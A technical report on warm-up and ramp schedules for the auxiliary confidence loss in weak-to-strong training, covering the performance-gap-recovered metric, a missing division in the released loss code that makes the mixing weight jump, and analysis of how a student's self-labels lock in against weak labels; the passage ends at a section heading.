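# Warm-up and ramp schedules for the auxiliary confidence loss in weak-to-strong training

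## Training on weak labels and on the student's own predictions

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a capable model on labels produced by a less capable one. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned general abilities from a very large dataset during pretraining. A team at OpenAI proposed the setup in December 2023 as a stand-in for a problem it expected to face later, when people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably check. Researchers can't test that situation directly, but they can train a large model on a small model's labels and measure how far the large model falls short of its full ability.

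The large model could often do the task better than the model that labels its data. The *auxiliary confidence loss* is a training objective meant to exploit this by training the large model partly on its own predictions. The weight on those predictions usually starts at zero and rises early in training, and the schedule sets the timing of that rise.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained three models for each task. The first, the *supervisor*, was a small pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels. Its predictions on examples it had not trained on became the *weak labels*. The second, the *student*, was a larger pretrained model fine-tuned only on the weak labels. The third was a copy of the larger pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels. Its performance is the *ceiling*, roughly what the larger model can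 do when its labels are correct.

The results relevant to the confidence loss come from 22 public language datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other areas. The team turned each one into a yes-or-no task. For instance, a multiple-choice science question becomes a set of question-and-answer pairs, labelled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, with as many correct pairs as incorrect ones. They split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. Examples that shared a question or a premise always went into the same half, so the supervisor never labelled a near-copy of something it had trained on. The weak labels were probabilities, so a label of 0.2 means the supervisor put a 20% chance on "yes".

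To score the student, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student that does no better than its supervisor and 1 for a student that reaches the ceiling, which is its performance when trained on true labels. In a side experiment with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a simple classifier on top of features from DINO, a vision model pretrained without labels. It reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 0.415.

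In the same experiment, a weaker version of DINO reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its ceiling was also lower, at 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 0.578. PGR measures how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling a student recovers, not how accurate the student is. It is also unstable when that gap is small. If the ceiling is two points above the supervisor, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

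### Why the student may copy mistakes

The standard loss for this kind of training is cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no question, with $p$ as the student's probability of "yes" and $q$ as the target, it is

$$\text{CE} = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and for any fixed target it is smallest when $p = q$. Suppose the true answer is "yes" and the supervisor's label is 0.2. The student then lowers its loss by becoming wrong in just the way the supervisor was. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues point out, plain training of this sort should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

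The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, even when trained only on the weak labels. Fine-tuning is short, and a large pretrained model already represents many tasks well enough that rough labels can bring out the right behaviour. A small model's peculiar mistakes seem harder to learn.

Burns and colleagues tested this idea with artificial supervisors. They took one model's internal features for SciQ, a science question set, and trained supervisors on only some of the features and students on more of them. Such a student can, by construction, reproduce its supervisor exactly, and the students barely improved on their supervisors. When the supervisor's mistakes were replaced with random ones at the same accuracy, the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. In another test, on the language tasks, they put the supervisor's label in the prompt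 so that the student could copy it, and average PGR from plain training was 0.002. The danger therefore depends on how easy the errors are to imitate as well as on how many there are.

Ordinary supervisors fall somewhere between these extremes. With plain training, Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is a sign of copying. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 test questions and a student gives the same answer on 80. At most 60 of those agreements can be on questions the supervisor got right, so at least 20 are shared mistakes. The same reasoning applies whenever agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy. Longer training can make the copying worse, because students overfit to the weak labels.

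### Two ways to write the loss

The auxiliary confidence loss gives the student something else to learn from. Write $f(x)$ for the student's probability of "yes" on example $x$, $f_w(x)$ for the weak label, and $\hat f_t(x)$ for the *self-label*, which is the student's current prediction turned into a hard 0 or 1. The *mixing weight* $\alpha$ is the share of the training target that comes from the self-label. Burns and colleagues define the loss as a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, with the prediction written first and the target second:

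$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

They also write it as one cross-entropy against a mixed target:

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

The weighted sum of the two losses equals the cross-entropy against the mixed target. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so averaging two losses at the same prediction is the same as averaging their targets. The mixed target is easier to reason about than two separate losses because it gives a single number that the loss pulls the prediction towards for each example at each step.

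The mixed target is older than weak-to-strong training. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) used it in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* for image recognition with missing or faulty labels, giving a weight $\beta$ to the supplied label and $1-\beta$ to the model's own prediction. They reasoned that a wrong label tends to conflict with what the model has learned from similar examples, so giving some weight to the model's predictions can help correct the labels during training. They also warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

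### One example by hand

Let the weak label be 0.2, the student's prediction 0.7 and the mixing weight 0.5, and let 0.7 count as a "yes", so that the self-label is 1. The target is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.6$$

The cross-entropy is about 1.034 against the weak label and about 0.357 against the self-label. Their weighted sum, here the average, is 0.696, the same as the cross-entropy of a prediction of 0.7 against a target of 0.6.

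The direction in which training moves the student's prediction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For cross-entropy, this slope is the prediction minus the target. When the slope is positive, training lowers the prediction.

| Mixing weight α | Target | Prediction minus target | Effect on a prediction of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
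| 0 (plain training) | 0.2 | +0.5 | Falls hard, towards "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | Falls slightly, towards a weaker "yes" |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.1 | Rises slightly |

At a mixing weight of 0.5 the student still moves *towards* the supervisor. It moves with a fifth of the force, though, and it comes to rest at 0.6 instead of 0.2, provided that the self-label stays at 1. So the loss doesn't have to make the student more confident on an example in order to matter there; it can be enough that the student's answer doesn't flip. For this particular pair of numbers the direction reverses when α passes 0.625. (In a real model the weights are shared across examples, so training on other examples moves this prediction too.)

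The formula does not depend on the true answer. The self-label therefore protects the student from the supervisor's error if the true answer is "yes", but it also protects the student's own error from the supervisor's correction if the true answer is "no".

### Hardening, the stopped gradient and the balanced threshold

Turning the student's 0.7 into a 1 looks like throwing information away, but the method depends on it. Suppose the self-label were just the prediction itself, held fixed during the update. The slope would be

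$$p - \big[(1-\alpha)w + \alpha p\big] = (1-\alpha)(p - w)$$

with $w$ as the weak label. That is plain training at a lower speed. The student would still end up at the supervisor's answer; it would only take longer to get there. Rounding to 0 or 1 puts the self-label *beyond* the current prediction, and this is what lets it pull against the weak label.

Holding the self-label fixed matters because it depends on the model's parameters, so the gradient of the loss could otherwise flow through it. In the code that accompanies *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI detaches the self-label, which treats it as a constant during each update, and recomputes it at the next step. For a hard label, detaching changes little numerically, because a step from 0 to 1 is flat everywhere except at the jump. For a soft label, it changes the method. If the gradient does flow through, training can reduce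 the loss by changing the target as well as the prediction, and the extra term becomes a penalty on uncertainty. Reed and colleagues note that their soft version is equivalent to an older technique of this kind, minimum-entropy regularization. Burns and colleagues tried such penalties, which push predictions away from 0.5, and found that they generally did less well in fine-tuning than the hard mixed target.

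The natural threshold for turning the student's predictions into self-labels of 0 or 1 is 0.5, but it can fail badly. If the student predicts 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.90 on a batch of four examples, all four get a self-label of 1, and the loss pushes the student towards answering "yes" to everything. A slight lean towards one answer can reinforce itself until the student stops distinguishing between examples.

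Burns and colleagues instead reset the threshold in every batch so that exactly half of the examples fall above it. In the batch of four, 0.70 and 0.90 get a 1 while 0.55 and 0.62 get a 0, even though both of those predictions favoured "yes". The self-label depends on the student's ranking of the examples, not its absolute confidence. The prediction of 0.7 in the worked example would get a self-label of 0 in a batch where most predictions were higher, and the target would drop from 0.6 to 0.1.

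This balanced threshold relies on outside knowledge that "yes" and "no" are about equally common, which was true here because the team had balanced the datasets. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of positives from the supervisor's predictions. OpenAI's code does this by matching the share of positive self-labels in a batch to the average weak label. Burns and colleagues describe the effect of balancing as small or neutral for most pairs of models and datasets and significant in a few. They also report negative results for confidence losses on highly unbalanced data and in runs without the rebalancing. Balancing is probably best treated as a safeguard against collapse, and it's practical only when there are few possible answers.

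### What the loss achieved in 2023

Burns and colleagues tested the loss on the 22 language tasks with base models from the GPT-4 family. These models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and their pretraining compute spans a roughly ten-million-fold range. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the tasks from about 25% with plain training to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap.

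That effect is very large. The team tuned their settings on smaller models and eight of the datasets, keeping the full GPT-4 model and the other datasets out of the tuning. The loss also worked as intended. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of settings, they matched the true answers better than they matched the labels they had trained on.

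Still, the figure comes from the setting that suits the method best. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain training, and the loss also helped little or did harm on some datasets where the gap between supervisor and student was small. This fits the example above, since overruling the supervisor helps little when the student is barely better. The largest students also trained with a higher final mixing weight than the rest, so size was not the only difference. For GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, Burns and colleagues say that plain training typically recovered about half of the gap, which makes the increase to nearly 80% look much less dramatic.

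The loss also has limits outside these tasks. When the team included the supervisor's judgment in the prompt, average PGR with the loss was 0.046, with an uncertainty more than twice that. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reports that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data, where a model must predict which of two replies a person would prefer.

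These 2023 results are a starting point. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reuses the three training steps, the PGR formula and the loss unchanged. EleutherAI's *Weak to strong* found only "possible signs" of consistent gains from the loss, and not even that from the other methods it tried. PGR is still used with newer models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents looking for better weak-to-strong methods reached a PGR of 0.97 on a pair of small open models, where two human researchers had reached 0.23. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, however, the results disappeared in production.

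The arithmetic so far has treated α as a given number, but a student's predictions don't deserve the same weight throughout training. In OpenAI's code, the student's output layer starts at zero, so before the first update the student assigns every example a probability of exactly 0.5, and a self-label made from that contains no information about the task. By the end of training, the student may be far more accurate than its supervisor. Reed and colleagues had already remarked that a learner's predictions deserve more trust as it improves, and a fixed weight can suit only part of training. The formula doesn't specify how much weight to give the student's predictions or when to start, so anyone who uses the loss has to decide both.

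## What a schedule specifies, on paper and in released code

A schedule is a rule that gives the mixing weight α a value at every update. For this loss the usual kind of schedule involves four choices:

- the *delay*, $d$, is how long α stays at zero;
- the *ramp length*, $r$, is how long α then takes to rise;
- the *shape*, $g$, is the path it takes on the way up;
- the *final weight*, $\alpha_{\max}$, is where it stops.

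Write $s$ for the fraction of training completed, so that update number $k$ out of $N$ has $s = k/N$, counting from zero. With $d$ and $r$ also measured as fractions of training, the schedule is

$$\alpha(s)=\begin{cases}0 & s\le d\\[2pt] \alpha_{\max}\;g\!\left(\dfrac{s-d}{r}\right) & d<s<d+r\\[2pt] \alpha_{\max} & s\ge d+r\end{cases}$$

The function $g$ rises from 0 to 1 as its input does, and a linear ramp has $g(u)=u$. With a delay of 0.1, a linear ramp of length 0.2 and a final weight of 0.5, α is 0 for the first tenth of training. At $s=0.15$ the ramp is a quarter complete and α is 0.125, and from $s=0.3$ onwards α stays at 0.5. The warm-up, meaning the delay and ramp together, takes 30% of training. If the ramp length is zero, the middle case disappears and α jumps straight to its final value.

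Software libraries already offer schedules with these parts. Optax, an open-source optimisation library, has a function whose arguments set when a value starts to change, how many steps the change takes, the power of the curve and the final value. For a value that starts at zero, the curve is $g(u)=1-(1-u)^P$ rather than the $u^P$ that the word "power" might suggest, so a power of 2 gives a ramp that rises quickly and then flattens. Halfway through, α would be at three quarters of its final weight, compared with one quarter under $u^2$. Two people who both report "a quadratic ramp" could therefore have trained with quite different weights.

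Expressing the schedule as a fraction of training also obscures how few updates a warm-up can last. The README in the repository that Burns and colleagues released includes a sample command with 1,000 documents. Half go to the supervisor. The student makes two passes over the other 500 in batches of 32, which gives 31 updates, so a 10% warm-up is over after four.

### Learning-rate warm-up and curricula

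The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model. Many training runs start with a small learning rate and raise it over the first steps, which is what "warm-up" usually means. Optax has a standard version in which the rate rises linearly to a peak and then decays along a cosine curve. Lowering the mixing weight α changes the student's target, but lowering the learning rate only makes the student approach that target more slowly. In the earlier example, with a weak label of 0.2 and a self-label of 1, an α of 0.5 gives a target of 0.6 at any learning rate.

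The warm-up of the confidence loss interacts with the learning-rate schedule. By default, the released code starts the learning rate at its highest value and lowers it to zero along a cosine curve, with no learning-rate warm-up. The first 10% of updates therefore account for about 20% of the summed learning rate, and the first 20% for about 39%. An early stretch with little or no weight on the self-label can thus shape the student out of proportion to its share of the updates.

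A *curriculum* changes which examples the student trains on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) train a student on labels from several supervisors and learn each supervisor's weight during training. In the first phase, which they call a warm-up, the student trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree, and every supervisor has equal weight. They chose the length of this phase by trying 10%, 20% and 50% of training.

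Their reason is close to the reason for starting α at zero. An untrained student might otherwise put too much weight on whichever supervisor resembled its first guesses. But their warm-up doesn't involve a self-label or α. One could run such a curriculum with the confidence loss at a constant α, or use a rising α on examples in random order.

### The published schedule

Burns and colleagues give their schedule in one sentence of an appendix. The weight α rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. In the notation above, $d=0$, $r=0.2$ and $g(u)=u$. The self-label and the weak label count equally at 0.5, but the self-label counts for more at 0.75. The sentence doesn't give a size cutoff for "the largest" students, so anyone working with another family of models has to choose one.

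The schedule has no delay, so α is zero only at the first update, and the student starts training very slightly on its own predictions at the second. In a run of 625 updates, α rises by 0.004 per update until it reaches its final weight of 0.5.

Whether those first self-labels contain any information depends on how the student's output layer is initialized. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues set its initial weights from the pretrained model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1", so the student's predictions could lean somewhat towards the right answers before any fine-tuning. In the released code, the output layer starts at zero, so all the predictions at the first update tie with the threshold, and the code gives every example in the batch the self-label "no". This does no harm because α is zero at that update, but it would do some under a constant α.

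Early stopping makes "the first 20% of training" ambiguous. Burns and colleagues trained for two *epochs* (full passes through the data) and stopped early based on accuracy against the weak labels on held-out examples. If the 20% is measured against the planned length and the stopping rule picks the model from 30% of the way through, α was still rising for two thirds of that model's updates. The student then trained at the final weight for much less time than the settings suggest. The stopping rule could even make this outcome more likely, because it selects for agreement with the supervisor, which a rising α tends to reduce.

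### What the released code computes

The repository contains the loss in a file called `loss.py`. The details here come from commit 6b450f2, one saved version of the code, and other copies may differ. The loss has two settings. One, `aux_coef`, is the final weight, with a default of 0.5. The other, `warmup_frac`, has a default of 0.1, and a comment describes it as a fraction of total training steps. At each update the training loop also supplies `step_frac`, which is $s$: the number of the current update divided by the total. One line then sets a multiplier:

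```python
coef = 1.0 if step_frac > self.warmup_frac else step_frac
```

The next line multiplies `coef` by `aux_coef`, and the product is α.

For a linear ramp over the first tenth of training, the multiplier would have to go from 0 to 1 while `step_frac` goes from 0 to 0.1. That requires dividing `step_frac` by `warmup_frac`, and the line leaves out the division. During the warm-up the multiplier is just the step fraction, which never gets above 0.1. As soon as the step fraction passes 0.1, the multiplier becomes 1. With the default settings,

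$$\alpha(s)=\begin{cases}0.5\,s & s\le 0.1\\ 0.5 & s>0.1\end{cases}$$

Because of the missing division, which is probably a slip, α rises gradually from 0 to 0.05 and then jumps to 0.5 from one update to the next. In terms of the four choices, this is close to a delay of 10% followed by a ramp of length zero.

A warm-up that covers a tenth of the distance and then leaps the rest would be an odd thing to want, and the comment in the file describes nothing of the sort. The repair is short:

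```python
coef = min(1.0, step_frac / self.warmup_frac)
```

Changing `warmup_frac` to 0.2 without this repair doesn't reproduce the published schedule. Instead, α rises to 0.1 over the first fifth of training and then jumps to 0.5. The unrepaired line gives a correct linear ramp only when the warm-up lasts for all of training, because the missing division would then be by 1.

The rest of the function does what the formula for the loss requires.

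Users are unlikely to notice the jump because the training loop records the loss, accuracy and learning rate, but not α. The training scripts have no command-line option for either setting, so changing them means editing the source. Every student therefore gets a final weight of 0.5, even Qwen-72B, the largest model on the list, whereas the paper used 0.75 for its largest students. A second loss in the same file, which multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities, accepts a warm-up fraction but never uses it.

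Burns and colleagues call the released code a re-implementation. They write in the README that it is "not well tested" and doesn't use the paper's exact settings, though in their experience it gives qualitatively similar results with large gaps in model size and several random seeds. The missing division is therefore no evidence that the GPT-4 experiments had the same jump, but it does affect people who train with the release.

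### The same run under each schedule

The main script uses 20,000 documents by default, half of them for the student. With 10,000 examples, two epochs and a batch size of 32, the student gets (10,000 × 2) / 32 = 625 updates. The last column of this table shows the released defaults with the division restored.

| Step | Fraction completed | Published, final weight 0.5 | Published, final weight 0.75 | Released code | Released code, repaired |
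|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.024 | 0.240 |
| 62 | 0.0992 | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.050 | 0.496 |
| 63 | 0.1008 | 0.252 | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 125 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 625 (end) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Steps count from zero, so the last update is step 624, and the final row gives the value at which α has settled.

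Through step 62, the released code gives the self-label a fifth of the weight it has in the published schedule for ordinary students. At step 63, the weight jumps to about twice the published value. For the example with a weak label of 0.2 and a self-label of 1, this moves the target from 0.24 to 0.60 in one update. The published schedule would move it from 0.398 to 0.402.

An average would hide these differences. Summed over the first 125 updates, α is 31.0 under the published schedule and 32.6 under the released code. The total weight on self-labels is nearly the same, but the released code applies almost all of it in the second half of those updates.

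The schedules also differ in how many examples the student has seen when α reaches its final value. In the released code, this happens after 63 batches, or 2,016 examples, so the student first trains on the other 7,984 at full weight. The published ramp takes 4,000 examples, so the student first sees the remaining 6,000 at full weight. The released training loop goes through the data in the same order in both epochs, so the same 2,016 examples get the nearly pure weak labels on the first pass.

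### What later papers may have run

Anyone who trains with the released code but reports the schedule from the paper's appendix will misdescribe their run. The actual ramp will be half as long as reported and will end in a jump, and the largest students will have a different final weight from the one reported. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a beginner's guide on the forum LessWrong, has its readers clone the repository and run it, so newcomers encounter this code early.

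Published descriptions often leave unclear which schedule was actually run. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) gives a final weight of 0.5 for medium models and 0.75 for large ones, with a linear warm-up over the first 20% of training epochs. This repeats the published settings almost word for word. It would be correct for a fresh implementation or a repaired and edited copy of the released code, but not for the released code as it stands.

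In its replication post, EleutherAI reports an α of 0.5 and mentions no warm-up. The replication code draws partly on OpenAI's. The post doesn't specify whether α was constant, rose smoothly or jumped.

The problem gets worse when a study compares several warm-up lengths. Suppose someone tested warm-ups of 20%, 50% and 100% of training by changing only `warmup_frac` in the released code, with a final weight of 0.5. At 20%, α would rise to 0.1 and then jump to 0.5. At 50%, it would rise to 0.25 before jumping, and at 100% it would rise in a straight line with no jump. The experimenter would think they had varied only the ramp's length, but its shape would also have changed, so either could explain a difference in the results.

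None of this shows that any particular paper misreports its schedule, since an author may have noticed the line and fixed it without comment. Printing α at a handful of updates, including the two on either side of the end of the warm-up, would show which schedule a run used. A paper could make this clear to readers by reporting those values and the commit it used.

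## Lock-in: when a student's own label sustains itself

In the worked example with a weak label of 0.2 and a mixing weight of 0.5, the student's prediction fell from 0.7 and settled at 0.6, so the student kept answering "yes". This is *lock-in*, in which the self-label keeps the student's prediction on the same side of the threshold, against the weak label, however long training on that example continues.

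The confidence loss can't work without lock-in, because a student can correct its supervisor's errors only if it keeps its own answer when the two disagree. When the student's answer is wrong, lock-in is called *confirmation bias*.

### Confirmation bias in image classification

This use of "confirmation bias" comes from semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. One common method, pseudo-labelling, uses the model's own predictions as the missing labels. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) used the term for what happens when a model gives too much weight to targets it generated itself and stops learning anything new. *Certainty Driven Consistency Loss on Multi-Teacher Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) adds that a model stuck on wrong targets is hard to correct later in training, and proposes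 starting with the most certain predictions.

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset of small photographs, using the true labels of only some images. With 500 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling got 52.44% of the validation images wrong, and the model became much more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on. Only about one image in each batch of 100 had a true label, so there was very little to correct the model's errors.

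Putting at least 16 labelled images in every batch cut the error to 35.08%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, cut it to 32.10%, and the two changes together cut it to 13.68%. With 4,000 labelled images, both changes together only cut the error from 11.40% to 6.90%. The bias was therefore worse when true labels were scarce.

Weak-to-strong training has no true labels to add to a batch. But unlike unlabelled images, every example has a weak label, which keeps a weight of 1 − α in the target.

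*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that extra pseudo-labels, made by clustering the images, helped more early in training. It concluded that the accuracy of the first pseudo-labels affects how much bias develops.

In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a language model answers each unlabelled question many times, and training uses the most common answer as the label and rewards responses that match it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can reinforce an error. If the most common answer is wrong, the reward makes it more common, so it becomes the label again by a wider margin. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports that models trained this way can improve at first and then collapse. It also lists recent safeguards, including one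 that intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched.

### The critical weight

The calculation below, which is original to this report, estimates how large α must be for a student's own label to sustain itself when the weak label is different. It simplifies heavily by treating each example separately, as if training on one had no effect on the others, and by using a fixed threshold of 0.5.

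Suppose the student favours one of the two answers. Let $q$ be the probability that the weak label gives to that answer, with $q$ below 0.5 so that the supervisor disagrees. The self-label for the student's answer is 1, so the target is

$$T = (1-\alpha)q + \alpha$$

Training moves the prediction towards $T$. If $T$ is above 0.5, the prediction comes to rest before it reaches the threshold and the self-label never changes. If $T$ is below 0.5, the prediction eventually crosses over and the student adopts the supervisor's answer. Solving $T > 0.5$ for α gives

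$$\alpha > \frac{0.5-q}{1-q}$$

The right-hand side is the *critical weight*. Under the published schedule, in which α rises linearly over the first 20% of training, each critical weight corresponds to a moment in the run:

| Weak label for the student's answer, q | Critical weight | Passed at, final weight 0.75 | Passed at, final weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 13.3% of training | never |
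| 0.1 | 0.44 | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 4.4% | 6.7% |

As the weight on the student's own label rises, the student can override uncertain weak labels first. A label of 0.4 barely favours the supervisor's answer, so a small weight on the student's label is enough to override it, while a label of 0 requires more than half of the total weight. A final weight of 0.5 is just too small to override a completely certain supervisor, because the target is then exactly 0.5.

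The released code loses most of this ordering because α jumps from at most 0.05 to 0.5 in a single update. At 0.05, the student can override only weak labels with $q$ above about 0.47, but at 0.5 every disagreement with $q$ above 0 can hold.

These times are the earliest at which a disagreement can hold, but whether it does depends on the student's prediction at that moment. With $q = 0.2$ and α = 0.5 again, a student predicting 0.51 gets a self-label of 1 and rises to 0.6, while a student predicting 0.49 gets a self-label of 0 and falls to 0.1. The gap between their predictions grows from 0.02 to 0.5, whereas plain training would have brought both to 0.2.

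While α is still below the critical weight, the student's prediction moves towards the supervisor's side of the threshold. If it crosses before α reaches the critical weight, the student no longer disagrees with the supervisor, and from then on the self-label reinforces the supervisor's answer.

Lock-in is milder under the confidence loss than in ordinary pseudo-labelling in one respect, because an α below 1 limits how certain the model becomes. With $q = 0.2$, a locked prediction stops at 0.6 when α is 0.5 and at 0.8 when α is 0.75. A hard pseudo-label on an unlabelled image corresponds to α = 1, so the target is 1 and nothing in the example's own loss limits the model's certainty. In this simple model, lowering α below the critical weight would also release a locked prediction.

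### Correct and mistaken disagreements

Neither the loss nor the critical weight depends on the true answer, so a student's wrong label can sustain itself as easily as a correct one.

When the student and supervisor disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose training locks in the student's answers on $N$ disagreements, and the student is right in a share $r$ of them. The student then gets $rN$ of these examples right, while adopting the supervisor's answers would have got $(1-r)N$ right. The difference is $(2r-1)N$, so lock-in helps only if the student is right in more than half of the disagreements when they lock.

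There is a useful link to accuracy. Student and supervisor score the same wherever they agree, so if they disagree on a share $D$ of the examples,

$$\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy} = D(2r-1)$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 training examples, the student is right on 64, and they disagree on 20. The student must be right in 12 of those disagreements and the supervisor in 8. Across all the disagreements, the student is right more than half the time exactly when it is already more accurate than its supervisor on the training examples. Their relative accuracy changes as training proceeds.

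But the ramp doesn't lock in all disagreements together, and they aren't equally good bets. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that a label of 0.2 goes with a true "yes" about 20% of the time. A student that answers "yes" to such an example starts with odds of four to one against it. If the student has accuracy $a$ on both answers and its errors are independent of the supervisor's, Bayes' rule makes the odds that the student is right

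$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{a}{1-a}$$

These odds favour the student only when its accuracy $a$ is above $1-q$. That means an accuracy above 60% against a weak label of 0.4, and above 80% against a label of 0.2. Real students share some of their supervisors' errors, so these figures are a rough guide at best. Still, they suggest that a rising α overrides weak labels in a sensible order if the student is improving. However, α rises on a schedule, regardless of the student's accuracy. If it rises faster than the student improves, it locks in disagreements in which the student is more likely to be wrong.

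The 2023 results fit the condition both where the loss helped and where it did harm. Because the loss reduced agreement mainly on the supervisors' mistakes, the students' extra disagreements must have been mostly correct. The loss slightly harmed the smaller students, which had less of an advantage over their supervisors.

A similar rule applies to majority votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses questions with two possible answers. Taking more samples makes the majority label more reliable if the model answers correctly more than half the time, but makes a wrong label more likely if it answers correctly less than half the time. For a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, the paper's bound implies that a vote over 65 samples gives the wrong label at least 99.4% of the time. The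 paper adds that such errors generally can't be identified without supervision from outside the model. In weak-to-strong training, the weak label provides that supervision, and a higher α gives it less weight in the target.

### What changes when examples share parameters

The biggest omission from the calculation is that all examples share the model's parameters. In the 625-update run described earlier, each example takes part in only two updates, so most of the change in its prediction has to come from training on other examples.

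Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this effect in majority-vote training on maths problems. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one model's first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label. Of 66 hard problems outside the training set that started with a wrong majority answer, 13 had a correct one after 20 updates, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

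This makes lock-in weaker for an isolated mistake than you would expect from the critical weight. The weak labels and correct self-labels on related examples can pull the prediction back across the threshold, which flips the self-label.

Mistakes with a common cause change the direction of training more than random ones do. When Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of correct reward labels at random, the average direction of the update hardly changed. When they flipped the same share according to the length of the response, the alignment between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, on a scale where 1 is the same direction and 0 is unrelated. With 31% flipped by length, it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly the wrong way.

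Burns and colleagues found much the same thing with false weak labels. Students overfitted to errors on the longest prompts much faster than to a real supervisor's errors, but often kept improving throughout training when the same number of errors was scattered at random. The same should hold for self-labels. If a student leans towards "yes" on long prompts, its wrong self-labels all push the shared parameters in the same direction, so each makes the others harder to correct and parameter sharing strengthens lock-in.

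Majority-vote training is only an analogue, and even there the cancellation was incomplete. On 500 maths problems, Wilson and colleagues' model rose from 74.7% to 77.2% majority-vote accuracy when it trained on its own votes, and to 84.5% when it trained on true answers. They also expect errors to build up when training repeats the same questions, as in a second pass through the data.

### Competition within a batch

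The balanced threshold changes the calculation too. It replaces 0.5 with a cut-off $t$ at the middle of the batch, so a "yes" keeps its self-label only if the prediction stays above $t$. If the cut-off holds still, the critical weight for a disputed "yes" becomes

$$\frac{t-q}{1-q}$$

With $q = 0.2$ and a cut-off of 0.7, the critical weight for a disputed "yes" rises from 0.375 to 0.625. For a disputed "no" in the same batch, it is only 0.125. So when the student leans towards "yes", its disputed "yes" answers become harder to sustain and its disputed "no" answers easier. In practice the cut-off moves with the predictions. An example keeps its positive self-label by outranking half of its batch, so one example can gain a positive self-label only if another loses one.

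Random batching weakens lock-in near the middle of the ranking. In a random batch of 32, an example that the student ranks above 60% of the dataset lands in the top half about 87% of the time and gets a self-label of 1. Otherwise it gets a 0. If $h$ is the share of batches in which it gets a 1, the average target is $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha h$, and the weight needed to keep that above 0.5 is $(0.5-q)/(h-q)$. For $q = 0.2$ this is 0.45, compared with 0.375 when the self-label is always 1. An example exactly in the middle gets a 1 half the time, and no weight below 1 can keep its average target above 0.5. Examples near the top or bottom almost always get the same self-label, so batching has little effect on them.

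Small batches also produce wrong self-labels. A random batch of 32 from a balanced dataset rarely contains exactly 16 true positives. The count is off by about 2.2 on average, so even a student that ranks examples perfectly would get wrong self-labels on 7% of them. With batches of eight, that rises to about 14%. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) sets α to 0.2 because the confidence loss can be random and unstable within its small batches. At that weight, in the simple model with a fixed threshold, a student can override only weak labels above 0.375. The loss still slightly improved the paper's students.

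### Collapse into one class

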